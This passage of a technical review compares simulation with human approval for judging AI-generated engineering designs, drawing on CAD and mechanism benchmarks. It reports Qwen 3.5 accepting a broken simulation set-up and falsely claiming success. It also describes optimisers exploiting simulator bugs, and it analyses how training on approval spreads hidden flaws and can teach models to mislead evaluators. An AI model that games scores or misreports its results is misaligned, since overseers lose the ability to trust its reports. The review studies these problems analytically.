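The cut removes only half a percent of the material, but it halves the thickness where the bending is greatest, which makes the stress there four times as high. The cut bracket is also the closer match by Chamfer distance. Both formulas average over the whole shape, but strength depends on the weakest point, as with the house frames. A person looking from above would also see no flaw in the cut bracket.

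Results from Son and colleagues suggest that similar gains in resemblance to a reference design can come with very different gains in engineering performance. They gave AI agents either a planning aid, which made them write out dimensions and load paths before any CAD code, or pictures of their design from 21 angles. With OpenAI's models, both aids raised the overlap with reference assemblies by about 0.09 on average, measured on the boxes around the shapes. On a separate set of engineering briefs, the pictures raised the share of requirements met by 6.3 percentage points, while the planning aid raised it by only 0.3. This evidence is indirect because the two tests involved different objects.

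Similarity is still the right measure when the task is to copy a known part.

### Designs that run, designs that are valid and designs that work

PhysDesignBench, by Momeni and colleagues, has 26 tasks, most of them involving optical devices on chips. The agent designs a device from a specification in 16 tasks and rebuilds a device from a published paper in the other 10. A submission is valid if it runs and meets rules on geometry, connections and operating limits. A valid submission gets an "engineering pass" if it is within 5 percent of every performance target.

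One task is to design a device that separates light into four channels by wavelength, using small rings tuned by heaters. Improving the separation can take more power or disturb a neighbouring channel, so a design may satisfy every layout rule and still miss its targets.

Eleven combinations of model and software made 176 final submissions to the 16 open-ended tasks, 70 of which were invalid. No combination passed more than two of these tasks, so at most 22 of the 106 valid designs met their targets. All submissions to the ten rebuilding tasks were valid, but each combination passed only one to three of those tasks. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol shared the best overall result, 5 passes out of 26 tasks (19.2 percent).

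Rule violations seem easier to repair than poor performance. GPT-6 Astra got error reports on 148 of its trial designs for the open-ended tasks. None of its final designs broke a rule, but most still missed their targets.

The agents' limitations may not fully explain the low pass rate. Before including an open-ended task, experts built a reference design that satisfied the validity rules. As Momeni and colleagues describe this check, the design did not also have to meet the performance targets, so the check doesn't establish that every target is achievable. This is less of a concern for the rebuilding tasks, which start from devices with published performance. Most combinations also had only one run at each task.

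Machines with moving parts need a different kind of test. *Can It Actually Work?* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced FunCADBench, which covers 46 families of mechanism, including clamps, locks, winches and alarm clocks. Each request states what the machine must do but not which mechanism to use. A clamp, for example, must close, hold an object and release it, whether it uses a screw or a lever.

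The tests therefore have to adapt to each design. An AI agent identifies which handle to turn and what to measure. A program then runs the simulation and determines whether the machine passed. Separate software checks the original geometry ten times per simulated second for problems such as parts passing through each other. Each model had one attempt of up to three hours per task, during which it could test and revise its design.

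| Complexity of task | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Grok 4.6 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (11 tasks) | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Medium (20 tasks) | 18 | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| High (15 tasks) | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All (46 tasks) | 32 | 22 | 19 | 14 |

At least one model solved 34 of the 46 tasks. All four models did worst where parts have to engage, release or slide against each other, as in latches and ratchets. The difficulty ratings are only a rough guide, since all four models failed the hinged toolbox, which has the lowest difficulty grade on every measure. GPT-6 Astra set up the final tests for every model's designs, including its own, which may have biased the results, though it didn't come first.

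The 70 percent for Claude Fable 5.1 and the 19 percent on PhysDesignBench measure different things. A FunCADBench mechanism has to work but usually doesn't have to approach the best known performance, whereas an optical device that works poorly fails PhysDesignBench.

### Revising a design with simulation results

Son and colleagues built a benchmark called Hephaestus-CCX from 50 engineering briefs, 20 for single parts and 30 for assemblies. They took the briefs from patents, datasheets, standards and engineering competitions, and turned each brief's limits into pass-or-fail checks. They tested eight configurations of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and two Claude models, all since superseded, on every brief.

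None of the 400 first designs passed every check. After one round of feedback from finite element results, one of the 400 revised designs did. The average share of requirements met rose by 13.4 percentage points, though the change ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 30.9 depending on the model and the kind of brief. The configurations with the best first designs did not always improve them the most. On single parts, the Claude Opus 4.7 configuration with the highest initial score fell from 32.7 percent to 31.4, while a GPT-5.4 configuration rose from 23.3 to 42.1.

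In the longest run, GPT-5.5 made up to ten attempts at each brief, and nine of the 50 designs met every requirement. On average, the designs met 60.5 percent of their requirements, compared with 38.8 percent for the same model after two attempts with simulation results alone. The extra attempts don't explain the whole difference, because the long run also included the planning aid, and the researchers added the 21 pictures at the second attempt. After the sixth attempt, the feedback also included how far the design missed each requirement and under which load, and scores rose sharply again.

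Son and colleagues classed four of the nine successful repairs as partly visible to an evaluator and five as not visible at all. One repair added bracing to a steel column, and a careful observer might have noticed that the bracing was missing. Another cut a spacecraft panel's mass per square metre from about 70 kilograms to 4.2 but left its outline almost the same, so nobody could have seen the reduction in a picture.

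Three of the nine had mostly sound physics before the repair and failed because they lacked labels or mass data that the checking software needed. Some of the 400 failed first attempts may have had the same problem, so a strict pass rate of zero does not mean that all 400 designs would have failed in use. But the agents met at most a third of the requirements on average, so missing labels and data were clearly not the only faults.

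Simulation can also reveal failures that appear only after repeated use. A gripper that Claude Fable 5.1 designed for FunCADBench worked in a short test. In a longer test, the object tipped over when the gripper released it, and the next grasp missed, applying 0 newtons of force instead of the required 10. A still picture of the gripper would not have shown this fault. After Claude widened the pads and the support under the object, the second grip reached 14.4 newtons.

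A repair can create a new fault, so the full set of tests has to run again. When Grok 4.6 enlarged a flywheel to keep a two-cylinder engine linkage turning, the wheel hit one of the cylinders, and the model had to move the wheel outwards.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether repeated attempts help a model only by giving it more chances to get lucky. Grok 4.6 succeeded on 19 of the 46 tasks with a single attempt at each. When it had eight attempts and started each from scratch, at least one succeeded on 24 tasks. When later attempts could read the designs, tests and feedback from earlier ones, the total rose to 36. Most of the improvement therefore came from the records of earlier failures.

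Engineers can already solve some of these problems automatically with topology optimisation, which starts with a block of material and uses repeated simulation to find where the material is needed. Berger and colleagues report that this took about 19 seconds on their loading problems. Their AI agents took about 29 seconds per round of revision and needed 2.5 to 6 rounds on average, so a finished design took roughly one to three minutes. The agents' advantage is that they produce an ordinary CAD model that an engineer can edit, while topology optimisation produces a rough mesh that someone usually has to redraw.

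### Pictures compared with simulator results

Three of these studies have tested whether pictures help a designer as much as a simulation does, but only with AI agents.

Berger and colleagues ran their system with and without its physics tools. Without them, a vision-language model reviewed pictures of each part and suggested changes. The safety factor was between 2 and 5 for 49 of 83 designs (59 percent) made with simulation results, compared with 6 of 27 (22 percent) made with visual review alone. A difference this large would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0008). All four models did better with the physics tools, though their separate percentages do not combine to exactly 49 of 83.

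Most of the 27 designs from visual review were too strong. The published percentages imply that 17 were above the range and 4 were below it. Someone who approved all 27 by eye would have wasted a lot of aluminium and accepted an underbuilt part about one time in seven. Simulation did not remove the risk of underbuilt parts for every model. A quarter of Claude Sonnet 4.5's designs were underbuilt with simulation, and the same share without it.

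The comparison was bound to favour simulation somewhat, because the simulator reported the same safety factor that the researchers used for scoring, which a picture cannot show. The drone experiment had a similar bias, because its table listed most of the inputs to the scoring formula. The researchers also switched off checks on whether the parts connected and stayed within the permitted space, so finite element analysis may not explain the whole difference.

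Son and colleagues provide a second comparison, using GPT-5.5 at one setting. The model met 19.4 percent of requirements on its first attempt with no aids, 29.3 percent with the 21 pictures, and about 37 percent with one round of finite element results and a second attempt. The pictures clearly helped, probably because many requirements concern visible features such as holes and interfaces. However, the two aids did not get equal time or equal numbers of attempts, so the exact gap between their results is not very informative.

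FunCADBench has the most informative test because Zhang and colleagues removed different kinds of feedback from the same system. The table shows how many of the 46 mechanisms worked.

| What the designing agent had | GPT-6 Astra | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and pictures, but no supplied simulator | 1 | 3 |
| A simulator, with the agent choosing its own tests | 8 | 10 |
| The full set of tests, reporting only pass or fail | 0 | 8 |
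| The full set of tests with detailed results, no pictures | 20 | 18 |
| The full set of tests with detailed results, and pictures | 22 | 19 |

Without pictures, GPT-6 Astra solved two fewer mechanisms and Grok 4.6 solved one fewer. These differences may be noise. GPT-6 Astra solved six mechanisms only with pictures and four only without them, and two runs of the same system could easily differ that much. The agents seldom looked at pictures when they had them, so losing them was a small change. They measured exact distances in the CAD program instead.

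The first row probably understates what an agent can do without a simulator. Agents in that group could write their own simulations but did not have to deliver designs ready for testing. Another agent had to adapt each design afterwards, and an incomplete adaptation counted as a failure.

A simulator alone was not enough. GPT-6 Astra designed an alarm clock, ran its timekeeping mechanism for ten simulated minutes, and tested the striker separately. It never tested setting, triggering and stopping the alarm as one sequence, and in the finished clock the hour wheel overlapped the alarm lever. In the full system, the required functions were fixed, so the agent could not skip any of them.

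The agents also needed feedback on why a design had failed. When the only feedback was pass or fail, GPT-6 Astra's successes fell from 22 to zero. It stopped early on 43 of the 46 tasks, typically with more than two hours left, and often reported that it lacked the evidence for a useful revision. Its score of zero therefore reflects unfinished work as well as bad mechanisms. Grok 4.6 usually continued until time ran out and produced eight working designs.

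These experiments show what helps an AI agent improve a design, but they do not measure how accurately a person would judge the same design from a picture. An engineer might notice the overlapping hour wheel at once, or might miss it by never looking behind the clock face.

### Training a model on simulation results

To train a model on simulation results, researchers have to combine several results into one score, and a simple sum can reward bad designs. A 3-millimetre version of the bracket weighs half as much as the 6-millimetre one but would bend permanently. If the score adds up marks for low weight, low stress and correct size, the marks the thin bracket gains for low weight can offset the marks it loses for high stress.

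Cui, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PhyCAD*, avoid this by first sorting designs into four levels:

- **Level 0:** the program does not produce a valid solid.
- **Level 1:** the solid is valid, but its overall size is wrong or it lacks a required feature.
- **Level 2:** the geometry is right, but the simulation fails or the part exceeds a limit on stress, displacement or mass.
- **Level 3:** the part meets every requirement.

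The model writes four programs for each request, and the software compares them with each other. A design's training signal is

(its level − the average level of the group) + 0.25 × its rank within its level

where the rank runs from −1 for the worst to 1 for the best. Suppose the four designs are at levels 3, 2, 2 and 1, so the average is 2. If one of the two level-2 designs comes closer to all the limits it misses, the signals are 1, 0.25, −0.25 and −1. Training makes designs with positive signals more likely and designs with negative ones less likely. Rank can change the gap between two designs by at most 0.5, while one level is worth 1, so a design at a higher level always gets the larger signal. Ranking within a level still lets the model learn when all four designs fail.

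Cui and colleagues made their tasks from an existing collection of CAD programs. They simulated each part in steel, holding one end and applying 100 kilonewtons at the other, then removed the dimensions from its description. The model had to design a part of the same general kind within limits set about 10 percent above the original part's stress, displacement and mass. Every task therefore has at least one known solution, which is an advantage over the open-ended targets in PhysDesignBench. However, the loads are not based on the part's actual use, and the stress limit ignores the most heavily stressed 1 percent of the material, so the test could miss a small weak spot.

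They first trained small open models to imitate 11,024 example programs, then trained them on simulation results from 62,670 other tasks. The table shows the share of 3,373 held-out tasks on which designs passed when each task was given one program and no revision.

| Model and training | Valid solid | Stress, displacement and mass | All requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, imitation only | 90.1% | 25.3% | 21.8% |
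| Qwen2.5-3B, then a flat score | 98.4% | 23.4% | 18.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, then ranking by level | 98.6% | 40.9% | 39.5% |
| Ministral-3-3B, imitation only | 95.6% | 40.5% | 37.4% |
| Ministral-3-3B, then ranking by level | 99.0% | 59.3% | 58.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no special training | 62.4% | 16.9% | 15.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, no special training | 73.8% | 8.4% | 7.3% |

With a flat score, more programs produced valid solids but fewer designs met all the requirements. The training would have seemed to work if judged only by the share of valid solids. Ranking by level nearly doubled the share of fully successful designs from the same starting model. All five small models that Cui and colleagues trained improved by 15 to 21 percentage points.

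The comparison with the large commercial models is less useful because the small models had been trained on thousands of tasks in the same format, while the large ones had one attempt and no simulator. About half of Claude Opus 5's designs met the stress limit and nearly half met the displacement limit, but only 8.4 percent met both of these and the mass limit. Many were probably strong enough but too heavy, which would match the overbuilt parts in the experiment by Berger and colleagues.

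The same approach works for requirements other than strength. Casey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Constraint Generation with Design Intent in Parametric CAD*, trained a model to add geometric rules to engineering sketches, such as "these lines are parallel" or "this circle has this radius". Two sketches can look identical, but if one lacks a rule, it may lose its symmetry when an engineer changes a dimension. Software can check this hidden constraint in a fraction of a second. The original model fixed the position and size of everything in 8.9 percent of sketches. Training it to imitate good examples raised this to 34 percent, and training it on the software's feedback raised it to 93 percent.

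### Variety and fidelity to the request

A model trained on a score may lose qualities the score leaves out. For example, the generator that Li and colleagues trained to make objects stand up eventually put slabs under them. The newer studies provide only partial evidence on whether this happens.

In PhyCAD, designs became more faithful to the parts of the request that the software could check. The share of Qwen2.5-3B's designs within the permitted overall size rose from 65 to 89 percent with ranking by level, but fell to 61 percent with the flat score. The size check is loose, however, because the upper limit for each dimension is twice the lower one. The only other check on shape is whether the required features are present. One request asks for a cylinder with "a complex curved profile", and neither check can establish whether the profile is the one the user had in mind. Cui and colleagues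 acknowledge that their requests only weakly represent broader design intent.

They do not report whether the trained models' designs became less varied. Variety matters because an engineer often has to choose between competing aims. A design is Pareto-optimal if no alternative is better on one aim without being worse on another. A light bracket and a stiff one can both be Pareto-optimal, and an engineer would want to see both before choosing.

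Cheong, Ataei and colleagues (2025) designed the training method in *e-SimFT* with this in mind, because ordinary sampling from a generative model may not produce a useful range of trade-offs. They train a model on simulation feedback, then sample from it by adapting a classical method, which sets a limit on one aim, finds the best design on another aim within that limit, and repeats with a different limit. For the bracket, this would mean asking for the stiffest design under 50 grams, then under 60, and so on. Casey and colleagues report that this training improved the solutions from GearFormer, an earlier model for configuring mechanisms.

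Another way to protect variety is to leave the model alone and adjust only the object. Zhan, Jambon and colleagues (2025), in *PhysiOpt*, do this for shapes from 3D generators. A generator represents each object as a long list of numbers, called a latent code, and turns the code into a shape. PhysiOpt simulates the shape under loads that the user chooses and calculates its compliance, which is

compliance = the applied forces × how far the object moves where they act

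A lower value means a stiffer object. Because every step is a smooth calculation, the software can calculate which small changes to the code would make the object stiffer. It applies them, simulates the object again and repeats.

Changing the code instead of the surface preserves what the generator has learned about how a chair or a glass looks. Zhan and colleagues fabricated versions of objects from before and after the process. An octopus-shaped chair originally sagged until its legs touched the ground, and a flamingo-shaped glass tipped over under very little weight. According to MIT News' *Mixing generative AI with physics to create personal items*, a user gets a finished design in about half a minute, but random fragments occasionally appear in the shapes. Compliance measures stiffness, not strength, so a stiff coat hook could still snap at a narrow neck.

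The method can lose fidelity if the code moves too far from the codes of ordinary objects. *Flow-Corrected Shape Optimization* (2026) addresses this problem, which it calls manifold drift. It applies PhysiOpt's compliance calculation to Hunyuan3D, a large 3D generator whose code for one object contains 262,144 numbers. Most combinations of these numbers would not produce a recognisable object, and a stiffness score alone does not penalise them.

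## What simulations get wrong

The 6-millimetre aluminium bracket passed its simulation with a safety factor of 2.9. That verdict could still be wrong in four ways:

- The physics model may omit something. The simulation fixes the plate rigidly to the wall, so it cannot show the screws pulling out.
- The loads or supports may be wrong. If someone leans on the bracket with 600 newtons instead of 200, the safety factor drops to 0.96 and the plate bends permanently.
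- The numerical solution may be inaccurate. A mesh with too few pieces near the wall can miss the highest stress.
- The requirement may be the wrong one. The free end sags by about 1.3 millimetres, which the stress limit ignores but which matters if the bracket holds a sensor that has to stay level.

### A step missing from the physics

In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra redesign a magnesium stent, a small tube of zigzag struts that holds a narrowed blood vessel open. Doctors crimp a stent onto a balloon, move it into place and inflate the balloon. This process strains the struts most at their bends. Simulating all of it took 17 to 39 hours per design, so the agent used a reduced simulation that left out the crimping and took about two hours.

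One of the agent's designs lowered the strain in the most strained bends by 25 percent in the reduced simulation, but by 14 percent in the full simulation, which the agent had never used. The reduced simulation omitted the crimping step, but that may not explain the whole difference, because the full simulation also used a different magnesium alloy and modelled damage.

The design was still an improvement, with 63 percent less damage at its most damaged spot when fully expanded. But it needed about 16 percent more force to crimp, and its neighbouring bends touched when it was fully crimped. The reduced simulation could not have shown either drawback. The full simulation is also incomplete, and nobody in the study built and expanded the new stent.

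### Loads and supports that do not match reality

Starostina and colleagues normally wrote the simulation set-up themselves. In a side experiment, six language models had to write it from a plain description of a bar under tension, a problem with a known best answer. Five of the models produced a sound set-up in 10 of their 11 sessions. The sixth, Qwen 3.5, did so in one of nine. In three of its other sessions, it accepted a set-up that ran but measured something else, and reported success. One such set-up had no pulling force on the bar, so the bar wouldn't strain and any design would have looked excellent.

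Supports can cause subtler errors. The stent simulation holds three points on the middle ring to stop the stent drifting, and this artificially strains the six nearest bends. When the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra the numbers without the physical description, it moved a link away from one of these bends. The change had no benefit and made the stent shorten 66 percent more as it expanded.

People can catch many set-up errors by looking at a picture of the simulation, provided the picture marks the supports and loads. Most people could tell whether a simulated park bench rests on its feet and carries weight on its seat. *MechFoundry* (Luo, Conte and colleagues, 2026) used such pictures to check simulations that an AI agent had set up.

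The agent, Claude Opus 5.5, received short descriptions of 50 objects, such as "a park bench". For each one, it produced a shape and wrote a brief on how people use the object, what holds it in place and what loads it carries. It then chose the materials and ran the simulation, inspecting a picture at each stage. Each object took 6.5 minutes and cost $1.30 on average.

Two panels of three AI reviewers, one using Claude Fable 5.1 and the other GPT-6 Astra, graded the results from pictures, the agent's report and its files. No human engineer graded the results. Under the rubric for supports and loads, both had to be in realistic places, the load had to have a realistic size and direction, and each support had to hold the object as the real contact would. A support failed, for example, if it had to pull on the object where the real contact could only push. A "high" grade required meeting every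 criterion fully, and a "low" grade meant failing at least one or only partly meeting three or more.

| What the panels graded (50 objects) | High from both panels | Low from GPT-6 Astra panel | Low from Claude panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 15 | 6 | 1 |
| Supports and loads | 24 | 5 | 0 |
| Materials | 19 | 19 | 5 |

The rate of seriously wrong supports and loads was therefore 10 percent according to one panel and zero according to the other. For materials it was 38 or 10 percent. The panels agreed only slightly better than chance, with a kappa of 0.19 to 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For a claw hammer, all three Claude reviewers graded the supports and loads high, while two of the three GPT-6 Astra reviewers graded them low. The panel that gave higher grades came from the same model family as the agent, which may have biased its grades.

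Both panels had the most trouble with soft parts. Luo and colleagues also tested two cheaper Claude models. Both panels graded 12 materials low across all three models, and 10 of those were in objects with parts such as foam cushions or rubber tyres.

A pass-or-fail verdict can be wrong even when the grade is high, because the rubric counts a load as fully correct if it is within a factor of three of a typical value. For the bracket, a threefold difference in load is enough to turn a comfortable pass into a failure. The reviewers could judge from a picture whether a loading case made sense, but the exact load has to come from a measurement, a building code or the user.

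### A mesh that hides the highest stress

Numerical errors are harder to see. Tosca is an industrial program that improves a part by moving the surface points of its mesh. Starostina and colleagues ran it on an example that comes with the software, a plate with a hole. The best design had a peak stress of 95.5 megapascals in Tosca's own simulation, but 109.4 on a finer mesh.

Tosca had put a sharp step in the edge of the hole, and its mesh was too coarse to capture the stress there, with only 16 pieces along a quarter of the hole. Refining the mesh raised the calculated stress less for designs that AI agents had made using the same coarse model, by 4 to 10 percent. However, the agents knew that a finer mesh would decide their scores, and they could only add smooth bumps to the hole.

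Luo and colleagues compared their solver with conventional finite element analysis on 47 of the objects they studied, using three meshes for each. Their solver divides space into cubes instead of fitting a mesh to the object's surface, which lets it handle the messy shapes that 3D generators produce. The two methods' deformation results differed by a median of 4.6 to 6.6 percent, depending on the mesh. The difference exceeded 10 percent on at least one mesh for 14 objects, and it was 80 percent for a knee implant with a narrow gap.

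Neither solver gives an exact answer, so these figures measure disagreement between the solvers rather than error. They also understate the uncertainty about whether a part would break, because stress depends on how displacement changes from point to point. When the comparison included those changes, the median difference was 16 to 19 percent.

### A target that misses the point

A simulation can be accurate and still be used to optimize the wrong quantity. Starostina and colleagues set Tosca to reduce the peak stress on the surfaces of the original stent that it could move. That stress fell by as much as 39 percent, but strain built up in fixed patches around the links and supports, which the target did not cover. The most strained point reached about 2.7 times the highest strain in the researchers' material data. They accept that an expert might have got a better result by setting Tosca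 up differently.

Percentages can mislead in a similar way. Designers want to limit how much a stent shortens as it expands. The original stent was 38.7 millimetres long and shortened by 1.33 millimetres, or 3.4 percent. A 41-millimetre stent that shortened by the same amount would score 3.2 percent without being any better. In early trials, GPT-6 Astra lengthened the stent in two of the three answers it gave when it had the physical description, so the researchers set the limit in millimetres. DreamHouse's generic frames also met a target that left out part of what the user wanted.

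### Designs that exploit the simulator

A simulator flaw that rarely affects ordinary designs can dominate the results of a search, because the search keeps whatever scores best. Researchers who evolve virtual creatures met this problem decades ago, and *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects their accounts.

In one case, a simulator moved its creatures forward in time using Euler's method, which assumes that speed and acceleration stay constant during each small step. This works well for slow movements but can create energy from nothing in fast ones. For a weight on a spring, each step multiplies the energy by

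1 + (ωΔt)²

where ω is how fast the weight oscillates, in radians per second, and Δt is the length of the step. If ωΔt is 0.01, the energy grows by 1 percent over 100 steps. If it is 0.1, the energy grows by 170 percent. Evolution favoured creatures that twitched small body parts very quickly and shot through the simulated water on the free energy. In another case, the simulator used longer time steps for simpler bodies. Creatures shrank to a few cells, sank slightly into the ground between steps, and moved along on the force with which the simulator pushed them out.

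Physical tests, like simulations, can cover too narrow a range of conditions. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary search to configure a reprogrammable chip to tell two tones apart, testing every candidate on the same small area of the chip. The final circuit worked, but it depended partly on cells with no wired path to its output, and it performed worse when he moved it to another area of the same chip.

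In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) used a language model to write and repeatedly revise programs that arrange solar panels in three dimensions. A simulator scored each arrangement by the energy it would collect from direct sunlight in Boston on one day in June.

The first search produced structures about four times as efficient as a flat panel, but some of their panels floated in mid-air. The simulator modelled light but not gravity, so nothing penalised floating panels. The researchers added a check that starts at the panels touching the ground, follows shared corners from panel to panel, and penalises any structure with panels it cannot reach. The next search produced stacked panels and slivers less than a millimetre across. The simulator did not treat these as solid, so light passed through them and several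 panels could collect the same light.

After the researchers fixed both problems, the best design with the same panel area as an earlier human-designed open cube collected 2.9 percent more energy than the cube. It collected about 2.3 times as much as a flat panel, far below the apparent fourfold gain.

Anyone looking at a picture would notice the floating panels, but probably not the slivers. Brenner and colleagues found the exploits by having a coding agent and a human expert inspect the winning designs. The repaired score still covers only one day, which they chose for illustration. One later design had its panels tilted 19 degrees south to match the midday sun on that date, and the score doesn't measure how it would perform in December.

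### Predictions against physical tests

Structural engineers test their simulations through blind prediction contests, in which teams submit predictions before they see the measurements. In 2007, 47 teams from seven countries entered a contest held by E-Defense, a Japanese facility that shakes full-size buildings. They predicted quantities such as the sideways movement of each storey, the strain at one point in a column and the time of collapse. For each quantity, the four teams with the smallest errors received 8, 5, 3 and 1 points, so a team could win even if its predictions were not close to the measurements.

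A later contest at E-Defense used a steel hospital building. Teams mostly predicted the overall response accurately but did worse on the local behaviour of structural components, even though they had results from earlier tests of those components. As with the house frames, one bad component can make a structure fail.

Another contest involved an aluminium slab on four steel columns that could rock during an earthquake. *Blind Prediction Contest on the Shake Table Tests* explains that the exact movement of a rocking object is very hard to predict, so the organisers shook the structure with two sets of 100 artificial earthquakes and asked for the distribution of the slab's movements. *Shake table testing of a rocking podium* (2021) reports that neither of the two main simulation methods was clearly better, and that accuracy depended on the values and assumptions each team chose.

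Teams that left out Rayleigh damping, a common formula for how a structure loses energy, made better predictions. Those teams may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that a more elaborate model isn't always more accurate. It also means that a simulation's output depends partly on the engineer who set it up.

There is much less physical evidence for AI-generated designs. Researchers have 3D-printed objects to see whether they stand and fabricated a few pieces to show how they fail, but these few demonstrations cannot establish how large simulation errors usually are. The chip-placement studies report post-route results but do not compare them with measurements from manufactured chips. *GenAI for Systems* (Tschand, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 275 papers on AI for computing systems, describes the available evaluators as often "slow, expensive, noisy, or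 incomplete".

### When simulator errors can be bounded

Errors in simulation are easier to find and measure than errors in human judgment, which is the best defence of simulation. Cui and colleagues call finite element simulation a source of deterministic feedback, meaning that the same inputs give the same result. A second engineer can rerun the calculation, inspect every assumption and change one at a time, which nobody can do with a rater's impression of a bicycle. However, a repeatable result can still be wrong, for example if the simulation uses the wrong load.

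Engineers can estimate numerical error without a physical test by running the simulation again with a finer mesh. If halving the size of the mesh pieces halves the error, the difference between the two results equals the error remaining in the finer one. For example, if a simulation of the bracket gave a sag of 1.20 millimetres, and 1.26 with pieces half the size, the exact solution would be about 1.32. Luo and colleagues found roughly this behaviour when they halved the size of their smallest cubes, and the median difference from conventional analysis fell to about 3 percent.

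An error estimate also shows which verdicts to trust. *MarkovSim* (2026), which tests AI agents on simulation problems with published answers, accepts results within 10 percent because sound models can differ by several percent. If the true value could be up to 10 percent above the calculated one, a design is safe only when

calculated value × 1.1 ≤ limit

The bracket passes easily, with a stress of 83 megapascals against a limit of 240. The 3.8-metre floor joist is too close to call, because its calculated sag of 10.5 millimetres is just under the 10.6-millimetre limit.

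The same reasoning applies to claimed improvements. Starostina and colleagues rebuilt and re-meshed four stents with almost no change to their designs, and the strain scores changed by at most 0.003. They therefore ignored differences below 0.004, or 2.5 percent of the original score. The agent's best design improved the score by 32 percent, so mesh noise cannot explain the gain.

Measurements can also correct the physics model. *Model Falsification for Predicting Dynamical Responses of Uncertain Structural Systems* (2025) starts with many candidate models of a building, discards those that contradict its recorded response to one earthquake, and uses the rest to predict its response to others. In a numerical example, the models kept after comparison with data from the El Centro earthquake predicted the response to the Kobe earthquake with an average error below 1.5 percent, even with heavy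 measurement noise. The building in this example was a computer model, though, and a real building may behave unlike any of the candidates.

All these methods work best when the designs being judged resemble the ones used to measure the error. Optimisation can select designs that don't. Suppose one design in 10,000 triggers a bug that gives it an unbeatable score. An engineer who physically tests 100 random designs has about a 1 percent chance of encountering the bug, and would probably conclude that the simulator is accurate. A program that tries 100,000 random designs and returns the best one will almost certainly return a design that triggers the bug. A guided search can find one in far fewer tries. The solar-panel search, for example, had produced floating panels by its 104th candidate.

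Restricting the search helps. The stent agent could run only 15 simulations, including one of the original design, and build only connected shapes within set dimensions. The tested design kept more than half of its improvement in the full simulation.

Another safeguard is to test the winning design with a different simulation or a physical specimen that played no part in the search. Jiang and colleagues tested their AI-designed buildings this way, and most attempts failed at least one of the additional checks. The test remains independent only as long as its results do not guide the next search. If designers use the failures to revise the score, as Brenner and colleagues did, they need a new test for later designs.

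## Training on approval when evaluators cannot see everything

A search that scores designs with a simulator tends to find the simulator's bugs. Training a generator on people's approval carries a similar risk, because people can approve designs whose flaws they cannot see.

### What a reward model can learn from a picture

Call a design x, and call the material that the evaluator sees o(x), such as a rendering. If two designs have the same o(x), people will on average rate them the same. Even a reward model that receives the full CAD file gets nothing from those ratings that would teach it to prefer one design to the other. At best, it learns

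score of x = average value of all designs that look like x

where common designs count for more in the average than rare ones.

Suppose 2 in 100 plates that look like the 6-millimetre aluminium bracket from above have a cut on the underside that makes them fail. An ideal evaluator who sees only the top would give every plate that looks this way a 98 percent chance of holding its load. For ordinary brackets, no judgment from above can be better. If a generator then starts to cut the underside of every plate, the picture and the score stay the same, but all the plates fail.

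The score was accurate for the mix of designs that people rated, but training changes that mix. Training does not favor the cut in this example, because cut and uncut plates score the same, but it does favor flaws that make a design look better. For example, removing a post from the middle of a living room makes the room more attractive but may leave the joists spanning too far, which an evaluator cannot see once the ceiling is up. Such cases are probably common, because money, material and space used for a hidden requirement are not available for anything visible.

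### How repeated selection spreads a hidden flaw

Suppose one design in five has a hidden flaw that also makes it look better. Evaluators approve 90 percent of the flawed designs and 60 percent of the sound ones. Developers then retrain the generator so that its next batch has the same mix as the approved designs, and repeat the process. (All these numbers are illustrative.)

The first 100 designs include 20 flawed ones and 80 sound ones. Evaluators approve 18 and 48 of them, so 18 of the 66 approved designs, or 27 percent, are flawed. Each round multiplies the odds of a flaw by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5:

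odds of a flaw after n rounds = 0.25 × 1.5ⁿ

| Rounds of selection | Flawed designs | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 66% |
| 1 | 27% | 68% |
| 4 | 56% | 77% |
| 10 | 94% | 88% |

A developer who tracked only approval would see steady improvement while the share of sound designs fell from 80 percent to about 6.

This result assumes that flaws and appeal are correlated, so that evaluators approve flawed designs more often than sound ones. If they approved both kinds equally often, the share of flawed designs would stay at 20 percent. If they approved 50 percent of flawed designs and 60 percent of sound ones, the share would fall to 4 percent after ten rounds. Being strict doesn't help by itself. Evaluators who approve only 9 percent of flawed designs and 6 percent of sound ones spread the flaw just as fast as the lenient evaluators in the table, because the ratio of the two approval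 rates is the same.

The example also treats all sound designs as equally appealing. Suppose instead that evaluators approve half of the sound designs 95 percent of the time and the other half 25 percent of the time, which still averages 60 percent. The share of flawed designs now peaks at about 30 percent after two or three rounds, then falls to 5 percent after 40 rounds because the most appealing designs are sound. Average approval rates predict the early results, but the results after many rounds depend on whether the most appealing designs have the flaw.

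Reinforcement learning doesn't usually proceed in rounds like these, but it has a similar effect. Its usual goal, as described earlier, is the average score minus β times the distance from the original model. If developers measure distance by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard choice, then the model that best meets this goal produces each design with

new frequency ∝ old frequency × e^(score/β)

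Ten rounds of selection give the same result as using the logarithm of the approval rate as the score and setting β to 1/10. A low β lets the generator move far from the original model, as many rounds of selection do.

### What the theorems say

Casper and colleagues call this problem partial observability and class it as tractable, meaning that developers could solve it while still training on human feedback, for example by showing people more. They class two related problems as fundamental. People misjudge difficult work even when they have all the information, and models can learn to mislead them. They acknowledge that the line between tractable and fundamental problems is not sharp. A joist behind cladding is a case of partial observability, while the eight brackets, whose layouts raters could see in full, fall under the fundamental problems.

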